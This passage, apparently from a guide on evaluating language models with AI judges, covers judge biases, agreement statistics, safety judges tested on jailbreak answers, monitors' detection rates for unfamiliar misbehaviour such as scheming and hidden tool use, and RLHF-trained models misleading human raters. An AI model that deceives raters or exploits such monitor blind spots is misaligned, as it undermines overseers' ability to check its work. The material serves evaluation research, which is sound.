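Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and put the reworded copy in front of the original list. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer in 9% of cases, but GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred it in 91%.

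Newer judges seem less swayed by answer length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. However, Yang, Hou and Yang (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, 2026) still found an effect when they added harmless padding to answers. On their measure, length bias was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. How much length bias researchers find evidently depends on how they test for it.

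Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues did not regard this as proof of self-preference, because the judges also favoured some other models and the data were limited. A controlled test would rewrite one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard to do.

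A wrong answer can also mislead a judge about a problem the judge can solve. On ten maths questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer 14 times out of 20. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and then judged with its own solution as a reference, it made this mistake 3 times out of 20.

An answer's layout can affect a judge's verdict. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed answers in ways that should not affect the verdict. On a set of harmful requests and a set of school essays, changes to blank lines, spacing or indentation tended to affect the four judges more than rewording did. Each test used only about ten answers, so the results are a reason to check a judge but not an estimate of how often it fails.

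### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If two raters each pass most answers, they will often agree even if neither has read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label.

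Suppose a person and an AI judge each pass 80 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 80. By chance, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 68%. Kappa measures how far the raters get from chance to perfect agreement, and here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Of 100 answers, the person and the AI judge both pass 70 and both fail 10, and each passes 10 that the other fails. If the person is right every time, the judge catches only 10 of the 20 bad answers.

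It isn't safe to assume either measure will hold for a new source. The table shows how this judge's results change with the mix of good and bad answers if it still passes 87.5% of the good ones and catches half of the bad ones.

| Share of answers that are good | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 0.375 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.375 |
| 95% | 86% | 0.20 |

Raw agreement is highest where kappa is lowest, even though the judge's error rates stay the same. Reporting the error rates separately for good and bad answers is therefore more informative than either measure.

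Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for all 21 judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but kappa was 0.38 to 0.51. The gap ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points, counting a kappa of 0.01 as one point.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but chance seems to explain only part of it. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer, second answer or tie), and they put chance agreement at about one third. At that rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.77, but its reported kappa was 0.51. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, most of the gap comes from how judges handle ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was only about 10 points.

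Judges' rankings also changed between datasets, which is a more serious finding for out-of-distribution testing. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the full list of ranks shows 15.) Many judges had similar kappa scores on MT-Bench, so small differences moved them several places. But Llama's fall reflected a real loss of accuracy, since its kappa dropped from 0.47 to 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.49 to 0.88, so testing on MT-Bench alone would have hidden most of the difference between these two judges.

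Yang and colleagues also found that no judge was best on all four of their datasets. Using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge instead of the 1.7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on a set of deliberately misleading pairs, but made almost no difference on a broader set of instructions, where accuracy went from 78% to 77%.

### Safety judges under attack

Safety tests often use attacks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer a harmful request. The resulting answers can look very different from the ones researchers used to check the judge.

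*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four specialised safety judges on answers to harmful requests. The researchers put 100 such requests to four open-weight models, using five methods of attack. One method repeated the plain request, while others added strings of odd characters or had another model reword it. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

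On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more than half of the time. Three kinds of shift affected their accuracy:

- **Attack.** On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing.
- **Model.** For plain requests, another judge was right about 45% of Llama's answers and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.
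- **Data.** Some requests were much harder to judge than others. On the 41 easiest, average accuracy rose to 70%.

These figures exaggerate how badly the judges would do on everything a model writes. To save labour, people labelled only answers that a different AI judge had flagged as harmful, and just 22% of these were harmful. That judge had therefore misclassified every harmless answer in the test, and the test lacked refusals that are easy to recognise as harmless. The judges being tested were also older models built for safety classification. By contrast, in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of answers to external safety benchmarks.

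The study still shows that judges' mistakes can distort comparisons between attacks. Best-of-N, one of the five methods, makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times. Researchers usually count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would flag about ten in 10,000 tries, even if the model refused every time. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the most successful attack but came last after the researchers allowed for false alarms.

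### Old standards and unfamiliar failures

A new setting may also have its own rules about what is acceptable. Developers usually write these rules into the judge's prompt, but Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that judges often fail to apply them.

Thirteen judges received a standard safety policy and then two altered versions. One classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. The other classified even neutral information on a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the new rules should have changed more than 15%.

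When the team kept the same rules but asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges followed the changes more than twice as well, so they had not simply misunderstood the rules. Removing the standard policy made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that the judges had been relying on ideas of safety from their training. A charity that supports people who self-harm might write a careful policy for its assistant and still get verdicts based on an AI company's general policy.

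Judges were better at using new facts. For 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts a judge catches with how often its warnings are right. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on prompts with rarer words, so new information seems to influence them most when the material is least familiar.

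Some failures may be unlike anything the judge has learnt to recognise. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using monitors, which are models that read conversations and flag misbehaviour. Commercial monitors have seen so many examples that it is hard to find a failure new to them, so the team trained its own on a narrow set of safe and unsafe conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of that set. They set the threshold for flagging so that a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

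The table shows the results for a monitor based on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% |
| Giving in to an attack | 46.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% |

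The average for the seven unfamiliar kinds is 31%, while the paper's headline figure of 39% also includes the familiar kind. Commercial monitors have broader training and probably do better on these failures, but they may similarly miss failures nobody has collected yet.

More varied training data helped only sometimes. Feng and colleagues trained monitors on six of the seven new kinds of misbehaviour and tested each monitor on the kind left out. They compared the result with the combined catches of separate monitors, each trained on just one extra kind. If variety taught a general idea of misbehaviour, the monitor trained on all six should have caught more. It did for scheming and hidden tool use, but there was little difference for most kinds.

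Adding a detector that flags any conversation unlike the training data, safe or not, raised the average for the unfamiliar kinds from 31% to 38%, but the combined system also flagged 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Including 20 Swahili examples in the detector's training data cut these false alarms to 8%. Such a detector may be most useful for choosing which conversations people should read.

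### When judges agree with one another

Developers sometimes ask several AI judges and trust the verdict if they agree. This works only if the judges make different mistakes.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agreement on the same material. Five AI judges and three people scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, on health, finance and everyday life. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters, where 0 means their scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

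| Criterion | Two people | Two AI judges | A person and an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Made-up content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

Mukherjee and colleagues treat the first two criteria as subjective. On these, the AI judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people at only 58% and 66% of the human level. On task quality, which depends on requirements a rater can check, their agreement with people reached 88% of the human level.

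A checkable criterion made the AI judges much more accurate, but they still agreed with one another more than with people on task quality. The difference was 0.112, about the same as for made-up content (0.110) and a little smaller than for language (0.149).

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that its safety judges also shared errors. If the four judges' errors were independent, each judge should have been just as accurate on answers the other three had got wrong, but one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on those answers. On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

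Shared errors make voting much less useful. If five judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same errors. When Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same judge, the correlation between errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 or more for Qwen3 models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46% to 48%. Panels that mixed models from different companies also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

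### How people go wrong

Researchers usually check an AI judge against human labels, which they treat as correct, but people also disagree with each other, and how much depends on the material. On one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, agreement among people reached a kappa of 0.92, while the best AI judge reached only 0.75. On another, the best judge matched human agreement with a kappa of 0.62, partly because agreement among people was only 0.56.

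People may also prefer text that sounds right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this by having people judge the correctness of answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference training that produced InstructGPT.

| Task and reward model | Human error rate before | Human error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
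| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The training made the answers more convincing without making them more correct. In the first row, people did worse than chance after the training. Early results also suggested that people accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. Human approval would therefore have risen even though the model had not improved.

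The effect came partly from a flawed reward. When the researchers trained a model with a reward for answers that were actually correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often. But developers often use preference training because they have no such reward. In those cases, human raters judge answers that training has made persuasive to people like them.

A judge's explanation may also sway raters. In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's reasoning when their choices differed from GPT-4's. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had presumably made a mistake, but others may have been persuaded by a well-written argument. People checking a judge should therefore label the answers before they see its verdict.

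Experts are not always reliable judges of unfamiliar material. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of colleagues from the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

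Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%. The discussions revealed differences of opinion about which techniques would work, as well as simple mistakes such as misreading a proposal.

To make the benchmark, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, though this figure often combines scores from two people who each rated one proposal. For the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

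Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, give or take about ten points. The researchers were clearly better at predicting one another's views. But nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research, so the benchmark cannot show whose judgement was right. It also leaves out the closer comparisons, where humans agreed least and a reliable judge would be most useful.

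### Where their errors differ

People and AI judges made different mistakes on the same proposals. Some researchers misread the text, which a second reader could catch. The models were sensitive to order, and some changed their estimated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the two proposals. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

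The main reason to use both human and AI judges is that their errors differ. One person's slip affects a few answers and another person may not repeat it, while an AI judge can make the same error in thousands of answers, and a second AI judge may well agree with it. But because the AI judge's error is so regular, researchers can find it with a modest calibration sample and correct for it.

Human and AI judges also have different strengths. On JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 96% of the time. An AI judge can also read every pair of answers in both orders without getting tired. People who know the setting are more useful where the standard is local or new. In Mukherjee and colleagues' examples, AI judges and people disagreed about things such as whether patients could afford or reach the care an answer recommended.

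Human and AI judges make some of the same errors. Both GPT-4 and human raters accepted wrong answers that looked plausible, and preference-trained judges may have learnt to favour some of the same things people do. A housing officer who checks an assistant's advice on deposits only by reading it may approve the same fluent mistake as an AI judge, but would catch it by looking up the current rule.

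## Combining human and AI judgements into one estimate

Suppose a housing association wants to know what share of its assistant's answers to tenants are good. An AI judge can label 10,000 answers, but people have time to label only 200. Several statistical methods combine the two sets of labels. They estimate the judge's errors from the calibration sample (the answers that both people and the judge labelled). All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, so any human errors stay in the result.

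The methods make different assumptions about what stays the same between the calibration sample and the other answers. This difference matters a great deal when the calibration sample comes from an old dataset.

### Correction by sensitivity and specificity

Rogan and Gladen published the first of these corrections in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. It uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate is then

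judge rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judge rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 80% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the true rate is 0.50 / 0.60, or 83.3%. The judge's figure is too low here because most answers are good and the judge wrongly fails a tenth of the good ones. It would be too high if fewer than 75% of the answers were good.

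Suppose those error rates came from the broadband customers' questions, but the judge's specificity on tenants' questions is 0.40. The same 80% then implies a true rate of 0.20 / 0.30, or 66.7%. The table shows both cases for 1,000 answers.

| Specificity | Good answers | Good answers passed | Bad answers | Bad answers passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 833 | 750 | 167 | 50 | 800 |
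| 0.40 | 667 | 600 | 333 | 200 | 800 |

The judge passes 800 answers in both cases, so a developer can't distinguish them using its verdicts alone. If the judge passed 80% of the answers from each source, a developer who reused the broadband calibration would report a generalisation gap of zero when the true gap was 16.7 points.

A judge still distorts the gap even if its error rates never change. The measured gap between any two rates is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In the first case this factor is 0.6, so a true gap of 30 points would be measured as 18.

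### Which shifts the correction tolerates

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good answers differs between the calibration sample and the new data, provided that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. In their simulation, half of the test answers were good, while the share in the calibration sample ranged from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only the correction stayed unbiased across that range.

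They justify the assumption by pointing out that evaluators normally use the same judge and the same prompt on both datasets. That is weak support when the dataset is new, because specificity is an average over different kinds of bad answer. For example, a judge might catch 90% of rude answers and 20% of answers with wrong legal advice. If five in seven of the bad broadband answers are rude and the rest give wrong advice, its specificity is 0.70. If the proportions are reversed for tenants, the same judge has a specificity of 0.40 there.

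Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answer length, style or the type of prompt could break the assumption. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. This helps only with differences that somebody thought to measure, so the calibration sample has to come from the new dataset to account for any others.

The corrected rate also has a wider margin of error than the raw one. Write J for the judge rate on n answers, T for the corrected rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of truly good and truly bad answers in the calibration sample. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample, is

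√[ J(1−J)/n + T² × Se(1−Se)/m₁ + (1−T)² × Sp(1−Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to each calibration count and shift the centre slightly. In the 83.3% example, with 10,000 judged answers and a calibration sample of 100 good and 100 bad answers, the standard error is 4.4 points. Having people label 200 random answers instead, and ignoring the judge, would give a standard error of 2.6 points.

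Using an AI judge, even with this correction, can give a worse estimate than using human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected estimate can be better than one from the same number of human labels. At 90%, it is better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a different set of prompts.

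### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the judge's average error directly, without splitting it into two error rates:

estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (human label − judge label) on the calibration sample

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People and the judge both label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source. People pass 70% of these and the judge passes 79%. The judge alone passes 13% of them and people alone pass 4%, so the average difference between the human and judge labels is 0.04 − 0.13 = −0.09. The estimated human pass rate is 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71.

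The combined estimate's standard error comes from two variances. The variance of the judge's average is 0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000 = 0.000016. For the correction, the squared difference between the judge's label and the human label is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so the variance of the differences is 0.17 − 0.09² = 0.162. Dividing by 200 gives 0.00081. The square root of the sum is about 0.029, compared with 0.032 for the 200 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 54 more human labels.

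If the judge were poor, the second part could be so large that people would do better without it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average on the calibration sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the estimate ignores the judge. The best λ is Cov(H, J) / [(1 + n/N) Var(J)], where H and J are the human and judge labels, n is the number of human labels, and N is the number of answers that only the judge labelled. In the example, 66% of the calibration sample passes with both people and the judge. Subtracting the product of their separate pass rates gives a covariance of 0.66 − 0.70 × 0.79 = 0.107, and the best λ is about 0.66.

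The table compares the methods on these same figures.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80.0% | 0.4 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 70.0% | 3.2 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 72.0% | 4.5 points |
| PPI | 71.0% | 2.9 points |
| PPI with tuned weight | 70.7% | 2.7 points |

The judge's own figure looks the most precise but is almost certainly the furthest from the truth. The sensitivity and specificity correction is the least precise because it does not use the 70% pass rate that people gave a random sample. For the same reason, it still works if the share of good answers changes.

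Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can give a biased estimate when the share of good answers changes, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 passed 80% of broadband answers when 83.3% were good, so its estimate was 3.3 points too low. If only half of the tenants' answers are good and its error rates stay the same, it passes 60% of them. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity gives the right answer, 50%, but PPI with the broadband calibration adds 3.3 points and gives 63.3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that PPI requires the answers with human labels and those without to come from the same distribution.

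With a large enough random sample from the new dataset, the tuned estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that estimating λ, the weight given to the AI judgements, adds error when there are few labels. The right weight also depends on what the AI judge is evaluating, so *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a separate weight for each pair of models it compares. In its simulations, the weights approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one.

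Adding AI judgements to a small human sample can make an estimate more precise. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels on 60,000 queries cut it to 3.50, about the same as using 48 human-labelled queries alone. Adding Claude's labels on only 3,000 queries worked nearly as well, because almost all the remaining uncertainty then came from the human sample.

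### The limit on savings

More judge labels can't remove that uncertainty. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any unbiased method of this type can save. With unlimited judge labels, a set of human labels is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its actual size, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. In the worked case ρ² is 0.33, so 200 human labels can do the work of at most about 298.

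Their main theorem applies when the judge's verdicts are right at least half of the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the effective number of human labels.

For example, if a model gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, a judge that is right about 90 of the 100 makes as many mistakes as there are bad answers. At best, it flags all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones, so half of its warnings are false and the factor is 1.8. If it misses 5 bad answers and wrongly flags 5 good ones, the factor is only 1.25.

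Dorner and colleagues checked the savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings slightly.

An AI judge that agrees with people on 85% of answers can still overrate one model by up to 15 percentage points and underrate another by as much. Without correction, it might therefore misrank models up to 30 points apart.

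The theorem's limit rises when the judge is more accurate than the model, from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes. A judge may also do well on answers that are much easier to check than to produce, even if it could not have written them. But evaluators often choose a new dataset because nobody knows how well models handle it, and the judge may be no more accurate there than the model. An evaluator who plans to save more than half of the human labels needs evidence from that dataset that the judge is accurate enough.

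### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

When human labels are very scarce, ruling out implausible error rates for the AI judge can help. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) jointly estimate the model's failure rate, the share of bad answers that the judge catches, and the share of good answers that it wrongly fails. They choose the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable, while keeping the judge's two rates within set bounds.

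The bounds come from the calibration sample. In the PPI example, people marked 60 of the 200 answers as failures, and the judge caught 34 of those. If we assume beforehand that every catch rate is equally likely, these counts give a 75% chance that the true rate lies between about 49% and 64%. The method then searches only within that range, which narrows with more human labels.

Shen and colleagues tested this method on data including toxic comments and unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B. Its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that set separate bounds for answers the judge rated with higher or lower confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

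Bounding the judge's error rates can bias the estimate. If the bounds exclude the true rates, more data makes the estimate settle on the wrong value. When failures are rare, the share of good answers that the judge wrongly fails matters most. At a 5% failure rate, a small mistake in that share shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the share of bad answers the judge catches. Reusing the broadband bounds for tenants would therefore be risky. The team's proofs also cover only fixed values for the judge's error rates, not ranges estimated from the same labels that the method later reuses.

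### Choosing which answers people label

All the calculations so far assume that people label a random sample. Random sampling is simple and safe, but it uses many labels on answers where the judge is nearly always right.

Stratified sampling sorts the answers into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each for people to label. The estimate is the average of the groups' mean human labels, weighted by each group's share of all answers. For example, an AI judge might score 10,000 answers, and people might label 200 of them, sampled from each group in proportion to its size.

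| Judge's view | Answers | Human labels | Passed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that it is good | 6,000 | 120 | 90% |
| Unsure | 2,500 | 50 | 52% |
| Confident that it is bad | 1,500 | 30 | 20% |

The estimate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.52 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.70. Its standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 3.2 for a simple random sample, because the evaluator fixes the number of answers from each group instead of leaving it to chance. The judge's scores affect only which answers people read, so even if the scores are useless, the estimate is almost as precise as one from a simple random sample.

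This simple design is hard to improve on. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) simulated different designs on datasets with complete human labels, revealing only the labels each design would have collected, usually for a quarter of the answers. Once answers were sorted into ten groups by judge score, the best fixed PPI-style correction within each group reduced mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Grouping and correction use the same information, so most of the benefit comes from whichever the evaluator applies first.

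Correction helps more when the groups are broad. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) give the judge a separate weight in each group. A judge may be reliable on questions with one clear answer but poor on open-ended ones, so a single weight would be a compromise. They prove that in large samples their estimate of an average is at least as precise as the unstratified version.

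A more ambitious design sends people mostly the cases where the judge's confidence is low, so the evaluator must then reweight the labels. If people labelled 20, 130 and 50 answers from the three groups above, the unweighted average would be about 48%, because most of the sample would be low-confidence cases. Weighting each group by its true size brings the estimate back to 70%.

When every answer has its own chance of selection, the evaluator divides by that chance. An answer with a 1 in 50 chance counts 50 times, because it stands for 50 answers like it. Applied to PPI, the formula is

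estimate = judge's average over all N answers + (1/N) × sum over labelled answers of (human label − judge label) / chance of selection

This removes the bias but can make the estimate erratic. If people label an answer that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection and disagree with the judge about it, that one disagreement moves the estimate for 10,000 answers by ten points. In the three-group example, taking only 20 labels from the largest group raises the standard error to 4.3 points, well above that of simple random sampling.

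So the design depends on how well the judge's uncertainty predicts its errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives an example where sampling by uncertainty did worse than uniform sampling because some selection probabilities were extreme. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes one safeguard, which is to mix in 10% uniform sampling so that no answer's probability of selection gets too close to zero. It also describes labelling only the answers with the lowest confidence. Reweighting cannot correct that design because the other answers have no chance of selection.

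Liu and colleagues' comparisons suggest that these refinements often aren't worth the effort. They tested an adaptive method on 19 question-answering systems. It beat a uniform design that used the same pilot labels on 18 systems, but beat the simple stratified design on only four. Another approach used a first batch of human labels to decide how to allocate the rest. It reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. It helped in only one of eight tests with human preferences.

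Evaluators can also predict, for each answer, whether the judge will agree with an expert. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains such predictors on features such as length, readability and topic, and uses them to pick the most reliable judges for each text. An evaluator could use the same predictions to choose answers for people to check. However, the study trained and tested its predictors on random splits of the same combined datasets, so their accuracy on a new source is unknown. This is a good reason to have people also check a random sample of answers from any new dataset.

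### Can the judge replace a person?

Developers sometimes want to drop the human labels altogether. In 2025 Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the alternative annotator test to check whether this is justified. It requires at least three people to label the same modest set of examples, then measures whether the AI judge matches the group about as well as its own members do.

The test leaves out one person at a time. For each answer, it compares how well the judge and the person left out agree with everyone else. Suppose housing officers Ann and Bea pass an answer, Carl fails it and the judge passes it. When Carl is left out, the judge wins because it agrees with Ann and Bea, while Carl agrees with neither. When Ann is left out, she and the judge tie because both agree with Bea but not with Carl, and a tie counts as a win for both.

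The judge counts as beating a person if a significance test shows that its share of wins is no more than a set margin below that person's. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper and faster. The researchers suggest 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people. On the ten datasets the researchers tried, some models passed on some tasks and failed on others, so passing on one dataset doesn't guarantee passing on another.

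Even on the same dataset, passing the test doesn't guarantee that the judge's average is correct. A judge that shares the officers' mistakes will do well. A judge that matches people on most answers may also do well, even if it is consistently harsh on one model, as GPT-4 was with the SFT model's news summaries. The test is useful for rejecting bad judges early, but a judge that passes still needs a calibration sample.

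### AI critiques as an aid to human judges

AI can also help people label more accurately by pointing out possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. The critiques also helped people find errors in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

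Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did the same for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

Those studies show that critiques help people find flaws, but this doesn't necessarily mean that critiques make pass-or-fail labels more accurate, because a person who believes a false report of a flaw will fail a good answer. This risk is greater when the critic is also the judge under test, because people may defer to its reasoning. Raters in the MT-Bench study were willing to do so about a third of the time.

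If people did that in the PPI example, and their first choices had been right, the estimate would move away from the truth while its interval narrowed. Only the judge passed 26 of the 200 answers, and only people passed another 8. Suppose people switch to the judge's verdict on about a third of each group, which is 9 and 3 answers. The human pass rate rises from 70% to 73%, and the estimate from 71% to 74%. The standard error falls from 2.9 to 2.3 points because the two sets of labels now disagree less.

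Human judges should label each answer before they see any critique of it, and again afterwards. The critique should come from a different model than the AI judge and cite something a person can check, such as a clause in a tenancy agreement. To test whether critiques improve the labels, evaluators can include some answers with known faults and some known to be sound. If the labels improve, the second set can serve as the human standard; otherwise, evaluators can use the first set.

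### A protocol for two models and three datasets

The following plan compares models A and B on questions from broadband customers (the training source) and from two new sources: tenants, and patients contacting a hospital's appointments desk.

1. Before collecting any answers, write down what counts as a good answer for each dataset, with help from people who work there. Decide which differences to report and how large a difference would matter.
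2. Draw 3,000 prompts at random from each source and remove any that appear in the training data. Have both models answer every prompt.
3. Have one AI judge pass or fail all the answers, without the models' names. Fix its instructions beforehand, and don't change them after seeing results.
4. Within each dataset, sort the prompts into four groups by the judge's verdicts: both answers pass, only A's passes, only B's passes, or both fail. Draw 200 prompts in total, in proportion to the size of the groups but with at least ten from each.
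5. Have two people label both answers to each of these prompts, without seeing the models' names or the judge's verdicts. Ask a third to settle disagreements, and keep the original labels to measure how often people disagree. This takes 1,200 answers across the three datasets.
6. For each model and dataset, average the human labels within each group and weight the groups by size. Calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and dataset, with the same weights, to see whether its errors have changed.
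7. Subtract each model's rate on a new dataset from its rate on broadband questions to get the generalisation gap. The human samples are independent, so the standard error of the gap is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates.
8. To compare A with B on one dataset, take the difference between their labels on each prompt and average those differences with the same weights. This accounts for some prompts being hard for both models.

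The results might look like this, with invented figures and standard errors in brackets.

| | Broadband | Tenants | Patients | Gap, tenants (95% interval) | Gap, patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
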